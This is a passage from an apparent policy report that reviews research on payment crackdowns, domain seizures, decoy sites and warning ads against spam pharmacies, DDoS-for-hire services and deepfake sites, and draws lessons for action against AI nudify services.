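Other suppliers were concentrated too. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain for under a dollar and rent a new host on demand. A new merchant account took days or weeks of checks, and even middlemen who rented out ready-made accounts asked for at least five days. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many programs changed banks in that time, but they moved within the same small group, and only one new bank appeared.

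Levchenko and colleagues inferred that banking was the weakest point in the trade. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist, which investigators could update with test purchases faster than sellers could find new banks.

In 2011 that was still an inference, though a good one from the evidence. The 95 percent is a share of spam, not of sales, and a program that sends a lot of spam may sell little. The researchers also had to assume that all of a program's shops used the same bank, though their own purchases were almost always consistent with this.

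### From a test purchase to a closed account

Payment crackdowns were tested in practice in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules on risky sellers in June and companies whose products were being counterfeited began complaining about particular merchant accounts in November. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) could track the effects because they were already buying from the same sellers and obtained the dates of many complaints.

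To get a seller's account closed, an investigator first orders something from the site. The card records show which bank took the money and for which account. The brand owner sends this evidence to Visa, which tells the bank to deal with the seller, and the bank closes the account. All but a handful of accounts disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

A purchase costs the investigator a few tens of dollars, but the seller loses far more. Banks commonly withheld 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller who was thrown out would probably forfeit that money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million.

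Over two years the researchers attempted 676 purchases from 40 affiliate programs, 25 for drugs and 15 for software. They completed 429, which went through 30 banks. They also had details of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programs. To see what effect the complaints had, they looked at the next purchase from the same program after each account dropped out of use. The table regroups their results.

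| What happened next | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. They didn't make pharmacies more likely to stop taking cards altogether, and the 13 percent represents only four accounts. Among software sellers, the share that stopped was twice as high after a complaint, but that is six accounts out of 16. The comparison may also understate the effect, because some accounts in the "no complaint" columns may have closed because of complaints that the researchers never heard about.

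### Why software sellers did worse than pharmacies

Before November 2011, four banks handled payments for 13 programs that sold software. Then one large software manufacturer complained about all the programs, and later about each new account they opened. Over the following months, the sellers moved through eleven new banks, and three of the original four stopped handling their payments. One of those three was a Latvian bank affected by an unrelated banking crisis, so the complaints don't account for all the departures.

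In late November, the managers of the affiliate program OEMPay told affiliates that the program's bank had "stopped working". They said they were closing until they found another and asked affiliates to stop sending customers. A poster on a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later that every software affiliate program had closed.

This was an exaggeration. At least two programs kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products and continuing to sell other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain about infringement. Another charged its customers through the merchant account of a car rental agency in Spain.

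The pharmacies had more money and more practice. PharmCash, a medium-sized program, had one bank account in Mauritius and one in Georgia when the complaints arrived in mid-November. Both accounts closed within two months, which was unusually slow, and PharmCash opened a new account at each of the same two banks. After a second round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China. Another program, 33Drugs, had working accounts at four banks at once, so it could lose one without stopping sales. McCoy and colleagues estimated that replacing a bank took weeks. They tried to buy from each program only about once a month, which is too seldom to show how many days of card sales a pharmacy lost while replacing a bank.

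Pharmacy affiliates still suffered. One complained in March 2012 that orders were failing at most programs and that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Sellers also took bigger risks to keep their accounts by miscoding their sales. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and the share of pharmacy purchases with a wrong code, such as one for a cosmetics shop or a grocery, rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to about 70 percent in the last two months of the study. Nudify operators who charge customers through a fake repair shop disguise their sales in the same way.

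McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it was persistent and covered every program, which left even banks used to risky customers with no reason to accept software sellers. They say that closing accounts "here and there" only raises sellers' costs. This explanation is plausible, but the software trade was also smaller and less profitable than the drug trade. With only two trades to compare, the effect of persistence can't be separated from the effects of size and profitability. The best test would have been an equally persistent campaign against the pharmacies.

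### Screening out the investigators

The method depends on completing a test purchase, so sellers learned to refuse investigators' orders. Over the two years, 14 pharmacy programs held orders until they had phoned the buyer. Some asked for a scan of a driver's license. One began to require a prescription after its operator had complained on a forum about the number of test purchases. Some shops rejected all cards from particular issuing banks, so the researchers had to get cards from several banks. A program that had lost several accounts hid its Visa option from American visitors but still showed it to Europeans.

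By 2016, sellers could buy this as a service. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes payment companies that processed cards for counterfeit shops and tried to block test purchases while letting real customers through. They combined ordinary anti-fraud software with shared blacklists, so an investigator caught by one company could be unable to buy from the others' clients.

Sellers' screening of buyers made enforcement slower and more expensive. Each test purchase now needed its own card, name, phone number and internet address, all matching the same part of the world, and sometimes an identity document. Screening also made failed purchases harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues failed to complete 247 of their 676 purchases, and they couldn't tell how many sellers had lost their banks and how many had recognized them as test buyers. An enforcer who counts a refused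 card as a success may therefore be counting a seller who only detected the test purchase.

Sellers also lose sales when they screen customers. When one pharmacy program started asking new customers for photo identification in January 2012, an affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were being completed. Some programs accepted orders only from existing customers, who accounted for roughly 30 percent of sales in the leaked pharmacy records. The threat of test purchases can therefore greatly reduce a seller's sales even if no investigator ever completes one.

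### PayPal and the DDoS-for-hire services

Most DDoS-for-hire services are much smaller than spam pharmacies. In 2014 most of them took payment through PayPal, partly because opening their own card merchant account could cost $25,000 to $50,000 in capital, fees and possible fines.

For about six weeks in the spring of 2014, Karami, Park and McCoy recorded which PayPal accounts booter services used, then began reporting the accounts to PayPal (*Stress Testing the Booters*, 2016). PayPal froze the accounts and the money in them, and looked for other accounts linked to the same sites. Accounts lasted just over a week on average before the reports and about three and a half days afterward. The 23 services studied were then unable to accept PayPal 63 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Seven of the 23 closed, and most of the others switched to Bitcoin or another substitute.

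One defunct service told visitors that PayPal's closures had left its owners paying for servers out of their own pockets, so the crackdown did put at least some of the seven out of business. Others may have been about to close anyway, since the study had no comparison group of services that PayPal left alone. The study may also have understated the crackdown's effect, because it tracked only stable services. Its first version, *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), began with 60 services and dropped the less stable ones, which might have closed at a higher rate.

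The surviving services worked hard to keep accepting PayPal. One used 22 accounts in under two months. Some sent customers through an intermediate page so that PayPal couldn't see which site they came from. Others made customers ask staff for payment details, which drove away people who wanted to pay and launch an attack immediately. Karami and colleagues argue that the services wouldn't keep losing money in frozen accounts if Bitcoin brought in as much.

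Leaked records gave some support to the idea that services lose customers when they can't take PayPal. Lizard Stresser took only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2 percent of the people who signed up paid, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two rivals that accepted PayPal. But Lizard Stresser had been in the news for attacks on the PlayStation and Xbox networks, so many of its sign-ups were probably just curious. Its support requests are more convincing evidence, because 42 of 225 came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal.

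The best record of revenue comes from vDOS, one of those two rivals, whose database was copied by a hacker. It covers the months before and after PayPal began acting against vDOS in the summer of 2015. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS earned more than $597,000 in two years. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports the study's main results. Monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before the crackdown and was just over $20,000 in the last full month on record, about a year later. The number of attacks fell by about 40 percent, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, although the attack records are incomplete.

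The fall was slower than those figures suggest. In August 2015 PayPal income was $12,458 below its recent average of $28,523, a drop of 44 percent, but Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, or 71 percent. This immediately replaced about half of the loss, so total revenue fell by only about a sixth. The owners then signed up with other card processors, which brought in $18,167 in September. Most of these processors soon dropped vDOS, probably because they had found out what it sold, and this reduced card income to $1,700 a month by the following June.

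By the end, vDOS must have been earning at least $18,000 a month in Bitcoin, about twice its Bitcoin revenue before the crackdown. Yet Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had paid vDOS by PayPal or card were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Both can be true if much of the growth came from new customers who already had bitcoin. In that case, the crackdown drove away many existing customers, and vDOS slowly rebuilt part of its business with customers whose payments card companies couldn't block.

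The whole trade followed roughly this pattern. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a later study of police action against these services, reports that payment pressure moved them from cards to cryptocurrency. Police were still able to seize dozens of large ones in 2022. Karami and colleagues had warned that their study was too short to show whether the effect would last.

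### Lawful sellers who lose their accounts

Payment companies also refuse lawful customers. *Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) collects cases of people in lawful adult businesses who lost accounts, and sometimes the money in them, with no warning, explanation or means of appeal. The British bank HSBC froze the account of a company that ran LGBTQ+ events, including sex parties, and its owner spent years trying to recover £20,000. A crowdfunding site canceled a pornographic performer's fundraiser for medical expenses because she had shared a friend's offer to give donors pornography. The bank Santander refused an escort a pandemic loan and reversed its decision only after journalists and members of Parliament took an interest.

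Beebe's strongest example is Visa's and Mastercard's break with Pornhub in 2020 over videos of sexual abuse. Pornhub moved to cryptocurrency and was big enough to negotiate with specialist processors, but as many as 250,000 performers who sold their own videos there lost income. According to Beebe, the site had already verified everyone who earned money from it, so the payment ban hurt people doing lawful work, and there is no evidence that it reduced the amount of child abuse material online. However, Pornhub did delete more than ten million videos, and some of those were very likely abusive.

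The payment companies reply that they are managing risk, not judging morals. PayPal cited fraud when it dropped adult content in 2003. By some industry estimates, customers dispute up to 4 percent of payments to adult businesses, against less than 1 percent for low-risk sellers. Beebe answers that disputes partly reflect stigma, and that the processor's business model matters as much as the risk. A specialist processor can charge a risky seller more, but a company like PayPal or Stripe gets its low rates by promising that all its sellers are safe, so excluding the whole category is cheaper.

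Risk might justify charging a customer a higher fee or refusing them at the outset, but not keeping their money for years or declining to say why. Banks may worry that an explanation would help criminals disguise themselves better, but a company can freeze the balance while it hears an appeal. Few nudify operators would appeal, because they would have to say who they were and what they sold.

The blanket bans also do little to stop abusive AI services. PayPal had banned adult content for two decades when Bellingcat's reporters found a Clothoff dealer taking payments through PayPal. Performers who describe their business honestly lose their accounts under these bans, while operators who lie keep theirs until somebody makes a test purchase. The procedure in *Priceless* is much fairer than a category ban because it uses evidence about one seller to close that seller's account. It can still go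 wrong, and the seller should be able to see the evidence afterward.

### Which conditions still hold

The software campaign had several advantages. Few banks were willing to handle the sellers' payments, nearly all customers paid by card, the sellers had a lot of money to lose, and a rich manufacturer had a legal right to complain. Campaigns against abusive AI services have some of these advantages.

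Nobody has repeated the 2011 tracing exercise for nudify sites, so it is unknown whether only a few banks handle their card payments. A police force or an attorney general's office could identify the bank by buying credits and never uploading a photo, so no image would be produced. The operator would receive a little money. In the 2011 study, Levchenko and colleagues paid no program more than $277, and they judged the harm small compared with the value of the findings.

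No manufacturer will complain about abusive AI services, and victims are in no position to pursue each new account. But an operator who poses as a repair shop has lied to the bank about his business, and McCoy and colleagues found that many banks quickly closed such accounts when they learned of them, no matter who reported them. The attorneys general who wrote to the payment companies in 2025 could do what the software manufacturer did if they were ready to make purchases every week, not just send a letter.

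Cryptocurrency only partly protects sellers from payment crackdowns. In 2012, sellers who fell back on Bitcoin, Western Union or payment on delivery did badly. In 2015, vDOS kept about half its revenue, and in 2025, Civitai kept about half its buyers after losing card payments. These two figures measure different things and are probably similar by coincidence, but sellers who can take only cryptocurrency still seem to lose many customers.

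Telegram Stars are a bigger change, because a card crackdown would barely touch the bots that take them. But Telegram is one company, while the banks of 2011 numbered at least 13. Investigators wouldn't need a bank's records to find the account, since the invoice comes from the bot. Operators never see the buyer's card details, so they would also find it harder to screen out investigators.

Banks closed accounts because Visa could fine them or expel them from its network. Nobody has played that role with Telegram. Apple and Google could put similar pressure on it but haven't visibly done so. The other candidate would be a regulator with the power to fine Telegram.

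Payment crackdowns do little against chatbots sold to criminals. *Stress Testing the Booters* notes that criminals who sell to other criminals are harder to cut off than those who sell to the public. WormGPT's known income came through cryptocurrency wallets.

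## Domain seizures, decoy sites and warnings in the DDoS-for-hire market

DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters, flood a target with traffic for a fee. Police have seized their web addresses several times, and researchers have counted visitors and attacks before and after. No comparable record exists for nudify services. Vu and colleagues report that booter subscriptions start at a few dollars and that about $20 buys a month of unlimited attacks. Most attacks last five to ten minutes, which is enough to knock a home connection offline but not a major website.

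Booters resemble nudify services. They are cheap, customers need no skill, and many customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or throw an opponent out of a game. Operators say they sell "stress tests" of a customer's own network, much as nudify operators say they sell photo editing. The market has many storefronts, some of which resell attacks that another service carries out.

The comparison between booters and nudify services has limits. Outsiders can count DDoS attacks from the traces they leave, but they cannot count the images a nudify service makes. Many booters bounce their attacks off strangers' badly configured servers for free, whereas somebody has to pay for the computers that run an image model. The nudify market is also much bigger. The booter addresses that police seized in December 2022 had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day in total, while the ten largest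 nudify sites had about 1.8 million a day in the winter of 2025–26, by the same traffic firm's estimates.

### The seizures of December 2018

Researchers can count booter attacks that use a method called reflection. The attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. To count these attacks, researchers run machines that look like such servers and record the requests that arrive.

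On December 19, 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains, in a week that the U.S. Justice Department said was historically bad for attacks on gamers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that the seizures immediately took only seven services offline, because the other domains were duplicates or belonged to booters that weren't working. Even so, the operation, which included three arrests, cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. Vu and colleagues, four of whom worked on that study, later put the recovery time after the 2018 operation at about six weeks.

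Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, examined traffic in three large networks around the time of the same seizures. Requests to the abused servers fell sharply, in one case to less than a quarter of their earlier level, but neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of victims fell significantly. Kopp and colleagues concluded that seizing storefronts doesn't help victims as long as the abused servers stay online for others to use.

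The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kopp and colleagues counted a system as attacked only if it received more than one gigabit a second from more than ten servers. When they paid four booters to attack their own network, the ordinary packages delivered about 1.4 gigabits a second on average. Only about a fifth of the traffic in their main type of attack arrived through the internet exchange where they took some of their measurements. An ordinary attack on another network could therefore have fallen below their threshold there, and they may have missed many of the attacks that stopped.

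One of the seized booters was running at a new address within three days. Its operator had registered that address six months earlier, and the researchers' old login still worked.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

The next campaign was larger, and Vu and colleagues measured it more closely. Some of the researchers helped the police by testing and ranking booters every week. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. The police redirected the addresses to a warning page hosted by the researchers, who could then log every visit. On May 5, 2023, the police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters. Nine of the 11 had already lost an address in December.

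| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median resurrection time | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new address to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized addresses registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | None that was statistically significant |

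The 23 operators who quit after December had no sites left to seize in May, so the May seizures mostly affected operators who had already decided to stay. The rise from 52 to 100 percent therefore doesn't show that seizures had stopped working. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed operators. Two of those who quit advertised their source code or addresses for sale, or looked for freelance work, and the others left quietly.

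Operators who returned had learned from the first seizures. The nine booters whose addresses police seized twice took a median of only one hour to reopen after registering a new address the second time. Operators also relied less on American companies, though 13 addresses are too few to measure the change well. If the first seizures caused this shift, each round could make the next one harder. San Francisco's lawyers and the FBI have both depended on American suppliers. Namecheap, which had registered 82 percent of the booter addresses seized in December, is also the most common registrar for nudify sites.

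Booters that returned quickly at new addresses did not regain most of their traffic. The replacement addresses settled at about 5,000 visits a day after two weeks. Vu and colleagues describe this as a loss of 80 to 90 percent, although their rounded daily figures imply 75 to 80. Most of the new addresses differed from the old ones only in their endings, but customers still had to hear about them. Operators announced them in Telegram channels, and the researchers' accounts at the booters never received an email. Many operators had also erased their records for safety, so customers had to register again. Some offered a free day or more as compensation.

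A nudify service with affiliates, a Telegram bot and customers who hold unspent credits might keep more of its audience than the booter figure implies. That figure is therefore a better guide to small sites with none of these than to a service like Clothoff.

The warning page also made it possible to check SimilarWeb's traffic estimates, which ISD used for nudify sites. SimilarWeb's daily figures for the seized booters rose and fell with the researchers' own logs but were lower. If the same is true for nudify sites, ISD's trends are more reliable than its totals, which may be too low.

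### Fewer visitors but almost as many attacks

Vu and colleagues used four sources to estimate how many attacks the December 2022 seizures prevented: two networks of the decoy servers described above, customer alerts collected by the security company NETSCOUT, and running totals published by the booters themselves. The last two columns are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models, which account for trends and seasonal variation.

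| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Simple fall | Modeled fall, December 2022 | Modeled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% | 37% fall |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% | Rise, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters favor | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% | 18% fall |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% | 9% fall, not significant |

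Police seized no booters at Christmas 2021, yet in two of the four sources attacks fell about as much then as they did after the seizures a year later (last column). Vu and colleagues accept that part of the 2022 drop was probably seasonal and treat their estimate as an upper bound. But attacks fell significantly in all four sources in 2022 and in only two in 2021, so the seizures very likely caused some of the drop.

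The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, while the seized sites stayed far below their old traffic for months. Both results would occur if customers moved to other booters over a few weeks. Suppose customers launch 100,000 attacks a week, 40,000 of them through sites that the police seize. Those sites come back but carry out only 8,000, so the total falls by 32 percent. Over the next six weeks, other booters gradually increase their sales by 32,000 attacks a week. The total is then back where it started, but the seized sites are still down 80 percent.

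Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of all attacks by the booters' own counts, survived both waves of seizures and stayed about the same size. The recovery came from new, smaller services, none of which gained a large share. In 2018, by contrast, one large booter grew by taking over customers from seized rivals, so the same enforcement method can lead to different kinds of recovery.

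Visits are also a poor measure of attacks. Nearly half the visits to the warning page consisted of a single request, and some of those visitors may never have bought anything. A customer who launches attacks every day has more reason to join a Telegram channel and follow the operator. The sites could therefore lose most of their visitors but a smaller share of their sales.

The limits of domain seizures are clearer in the May 2023 wave, which cut traffic to the returned sites by 70 percent. The traffic recovered within two weeks, and none of the four sources shows a significant fall in attacks. Eleven booters were probably too small a share of the market to affect the total number of attacks.

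### Ten vendors behind the resold attacks

Some booters sell attacks through an API, as some nudify services sell images. Webstresser, which police shut down in April 2018, resold capacity to smaller booters. Outsiders can rarely see this trade, but after the December 2022 seizures, programs kept sending attack orders to the seized addresses, where the researchers' page logged them.

Ten vendors received 97 percent of these API calls, and four of them were also among the ten largest booters. Within a week of the seizures, calls fell by about 80 percent, from around 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300. Daily callers fell from more than 1,200 to about 100.

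Most of these callers can't have been resellers. If 48 booters were half the market, only about 100 were operating, but orders came from more than 1,200 internet addresses a day. Even if some resellers used several addresses, many callers were probably ordinary customers who had automated their attacks. Vu and colleagues could not tell resellers from customers because they didn't know which machines the smaller booters used.

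The 80 percent decline also doesn't mean that resale fell by 80 percent. The calls went to addresses that no longer launched attacks, so the decline reflects how fast callers gave up on those addresses. A reseller who found another supplier and one who went out of business would both disappear from the log. Some callers didn't notice that the service had stopped working. Months after the seizures, one caller, probably a reseller, sent about 500 requests a day for a month and a half, trying to hit a few targets that the service could no longer reach.

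The 97 percent figure covers only the booters that the police seized, so it leaves out vendors elsewhere in the market. It still suggests that resale can depend on a few suppliers. Other underground trades are less concentrated. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), a study of people who sell hosting and similar services to criminals on Telegram, found that the most active seller posted only 3.4 percent of the advertisements. Investigators would need to look at nudify suppliers directly before assuming there are only a few.

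If a few suppliers are found, the booter case suggests that seizing their web addresses won't be enough. DDoS attacks recovered even though some of the largest booters had lost their addresses. A reseller needs only a new address and key to switch suppliers, which takes a few minutes if he already has an account with another one. Seizing the computers that generate the images should do more damage, because rival suppliers would need spare capacity to take on the extra customers, whereas booters can all use the same badly configured servers for free.

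The logs may be the most useful part of a domain seizure for anyone investigating nudify services. If the police took over a supplier's address and recorded the requests for a few weeks, they would learn the internet address of every storefront still sending customers' photos there. They could compare these with the supplier's payment records to identify its resellers, whom ISD and CIR could only guess at from matching menus and watermarks. The police would have to set up the page so that it didn't store the photos.

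### Search ads aimed at customers

The cheapest police measure against booters was a series of search ads. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google ads warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal.

Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the ads stopped. Richard Clayton, one of the Cambridge researchers who measured it, told Krebs on Security (2020) that the campaign cost less than £10,000.

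Comparison with the other countries makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, but it depends on British customers mostly attacking British targets. That is plausible because gamers often play against people nearby, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, has said that booter attacks are often regional. The ads prevented growth but did not reduce attacks below their earlier level. When police in other European countries later ran similar ads, the short-term effects were mixed.

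Vu and colleagues don't say why the effect ended, but new customers are a likely explanation. Someone who became curious about booters in August 2018 had never seen the warning. A campaign warning people about nudify services would face the same problem, because new teenagers start searching every month, so the ads would have to run permanently. A police force could afford that at under £10,000 for six months, though nudify searches are probably far more common and the ads would cost more.

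Warnings have also had some success with people looking for sexual images of children. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) cites an evaluation of the reThink project, which interrupted 2.8 million users, 82 percent of whom made no further searches of that kind in the same session. Many might have stopped anyway, and some may have searched again the next day. Earlier experiments with comparison groups are more convincing. They found that people were more likely to stop after seeing a legal warning, especially one that mentioned the police or tracing their internet address.

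The warnings depend on customers having something to lose, as the booters' customers did. Only about 2 percent of visits to the warning page came through public proxies or similar services that hide a visitor's IP address. Customers of nudify sites seem similarly careless, since many log in with their Google accounts.

Search engines can also remove booters from their results. The NCA sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and Vu and colleagues found that booters had almost disappeared from search results. The first few pages were mostly news about takedowns and the law. Nobody has measured how much this reduced attacks, but it shows that search engines can remove almost an entire category of illegal service, which they haven't done with nudify sites.

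### Police-run booters

Before the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency (NCA) set up several booters of its own, which looked genuine but gave people who registered a warning instead of an attack. The agency's *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023) announced the scheme in March 2023, when the NCA told visitors to one site that officers had collected their data and would contact them. Police visited a limited number of registrants.

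The decoys drew 7,001 visits in about two months, little compared with the booters' normal traffic. Visits peaked at 1,234 on December 30, about a third of the total for all seized and returned sites that day, and the decoys were mostly idle about a week later. Few people can have seen a decoy, so the scheme's main effect had to come from the announcement, which gave customers a reason to suspect every booter. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by Vu and colleagues, describes that doubt as a powerful deterrent.

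Some evidence suggests that the domain seizures and decoy sites made users more suspicious of booters (DDoS-for-hire services). Posters on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, warned one another about fake booters, talked more about arrest than they had five years earlier, and no longer assumed that booters were legal. Weekly messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months. But officers from the UK's National Crime Agency were posting on the forum and prompted some of the discussion, and the channels would probably have gone quiet after the seizures anyway. Attacks recovered in six weeks despite the suspicion.

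Buyers may also lose trust in a market if sellers fail to deliver. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) reports an online experiment that compared interfering with sellers' ratings to interfering with deliveries. Partly disrupting deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. The criminal chatbot market already has this problem, as several sellers took researchers' money and gave them nothing.

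### The Hansa takeover

Dutch police went much further in 2017, when they secretly took control of Hansa, an illegal marketplace on the dark web. After the authorities then seized AlphaBay, a large rival, many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police could watch real trade between buyers and sellers. The NCA's booters recorded only people who had signed up for a service that didn't exist.

The police could also learn more from a drug buyer, who normally has to supply a delivery address. Sellers on such markets depend on the reputation attached to their names, which they lose if they have to start again under new ones. Customers of booters and nudify sites have no such reputation to lose.

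The Hansa takeover depended on secrecy, whereas the NCA's decoys became most useful once they were widely known. After either announcement, anyone moving to a new site has reason to wonder who runs it. The measured effect on users may be modest. Vu and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Décary-Hétu and others of police crackdowns on the dark web, which found only minor deterrence in what forum users wrote. Some users said they had stopped, but others had moved to another site or become more careful. The study covers crackdowns in general and provides little evidence about Hansa in particular.

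A covert takeover of a nudify service would be hard to justify, because the police would have to keep making fake nudes of real people, some of them children, to stop customers from noticing. A decoy site that accepts a registration and then shows a warning avoids this problem. It could stop before the customer uploads a photo and still give the police his email address and a chance to talk to him. Vu and colleagues note that police-run services raise questions about entrapment, which a decoy avoids more easily if it doesn't advertise to people who weren't already searching.

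### Operation PowerOFF in 2026

Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign against booters, has continued. In December 2024 police seized 27 booters, arrested three people and identified 300 users. In 2025 Polish police arrested four administrators while American authorities seized nine addresses. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, several of the four administrators had run sites seized in earlier operations. An arrest can stop an operator who would otherwise keep registering new addresses, though it takes much longer than a seizure.

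According to Krebs on Security (2026), authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the control systems of four attack botnets in March 2026, which had taken over more than three million devices such as routers and web cameras.

In April, in the year's largest action against booters, police from 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and served 25 search warrants, according to CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown*. They also had more than 100 links to booters removed from search results and bought ads aimed at young people searching for these services. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* adds that investigators searched the booters' back-end servers.

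The police obtained data on more than three million user accounts from the seized databases and sent more than 75,000 emails and letters telling people to stop, or about one message for every 40 accounts. They probably couldn't match most accounts to a person, and many accounts may have been duplicates or abandoned. Still, they sent over ten times as many messages as the NCA's decoy sites received visits, and every recipient had an account at a real booter.

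Apparently nobody has published a measurement of whether people who received warnings stopped using DDoS-for-hire services. Police could test this by randomly choosing who gets a warning first, then counting how many people from each group have opened new accounts in the next database they seize. The same test would work with customers of a seized nudify service, but they need more careful handling. Some will be schoolchildren, and a letter to a shared home could expose them, or the person they made pictures of, to relatives.

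On September 15, 2026, the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which called itself the longest-running DDoS-for-hire service. The department had already seized another of its addresses in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). According to the seizure warrant, the service was responsible for hundreds of thousands of attacks or attempted attacks since 2022 (quoted in Alaska Native News, 2026, *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown*). Most seized booters lose most of their visitors, but NightmareStresser was still a leading service almost four years after the first seizure. The department declined to say whether it had arrested anyone.

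The security company Link11 reported that attacks on European organizations were down 42 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026). The strongest attacks, however, were more powerful than ever. The April seizures came too late to explain most of the fall, although earlier operations may have contributed. The figure is also one company's count of attacks on organizations, so it is a poor measure of attacks by the teenagers who buy most booter subscriptions, who usually target home connections.

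## Where users go when a site or tool is shut

Booter customers seem to move to another site within weeks of a seizure. People who make and share sexual deepfakes have also lost several of their main sites and tools since 2018. Some clearly moved elsewhere, but researchers can only count their public posts, not the images they make.

### MrDeepFakes, 2018 to 2025

Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in early February 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened about a week later. It became the "most prominent and mainstream marketplace" for deepfake pornography, according to CBS News, as cited in The Independent's *Massive deepfake AI porn site shutting down for good*. Most of the people in its videos were celebrities, but some were private individuals.

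On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it, and did so on May 19.

On May 5, a week after the House vote, MrDeepFakes posted a notice on its homepage saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that the site had lost data. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the forums and videos were already gone. The notice also warned that any site claiming to be a relaunch would be fake, according to NHPR. Booter operators, by contrast, usually send customers to a new address.

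The provider's reason for leaving is unknown, though the timing suggests that the Act played a part. Publicity may have mattered too, since CBC News and Bellingcat published investigations in 2025 linking a Canadian pharmacist to the site.

### Three other sites after the closure

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the House vote and the closure as a single event and measured activity on three other sites. They withheld the names of two to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum for sharing sexual material, with 2.7 million registered users and a section for deepfakes. Website B is an image site where uploaders categorize their posts. The third is 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where people ask strangers to find or make sexual images.

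The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. Activity on these sites rises and falls for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. They instead estimated what would have happened without the event by using a synthetic control, a weighted average of forums that the event should not have affected. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the deepfake forum before the event.

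Suppose a deepfake forum has 1,000 posts a week, a forum for amateur photos has 800 and a forum for webcam performers has 1,600. Three quarters of the amateur forum's posts plus one quarter of the webcam forum's gives 1,000. If those two forums have 900 and 1,600 posts a week after a shutdown, the same mix gives 1,075, an estimate of what the deepfake forum would have had without the shutdown. If the deepfake forum actually has 1,500, the gap is 425 posts a week. A real synthetic control has to match the forum over many weeks before the shutdown.

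To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each comparison forum as if the event had happened there. They then ranked all the forums by how much worse the match became after the event. By chance alone, a deepfake forum would rank first of 27 about 4 percent of the time.

| Site and category | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability of ranking that high by chance |
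|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 4% |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 4% |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 2% |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 2% |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 53% |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 17% |
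| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 10% |

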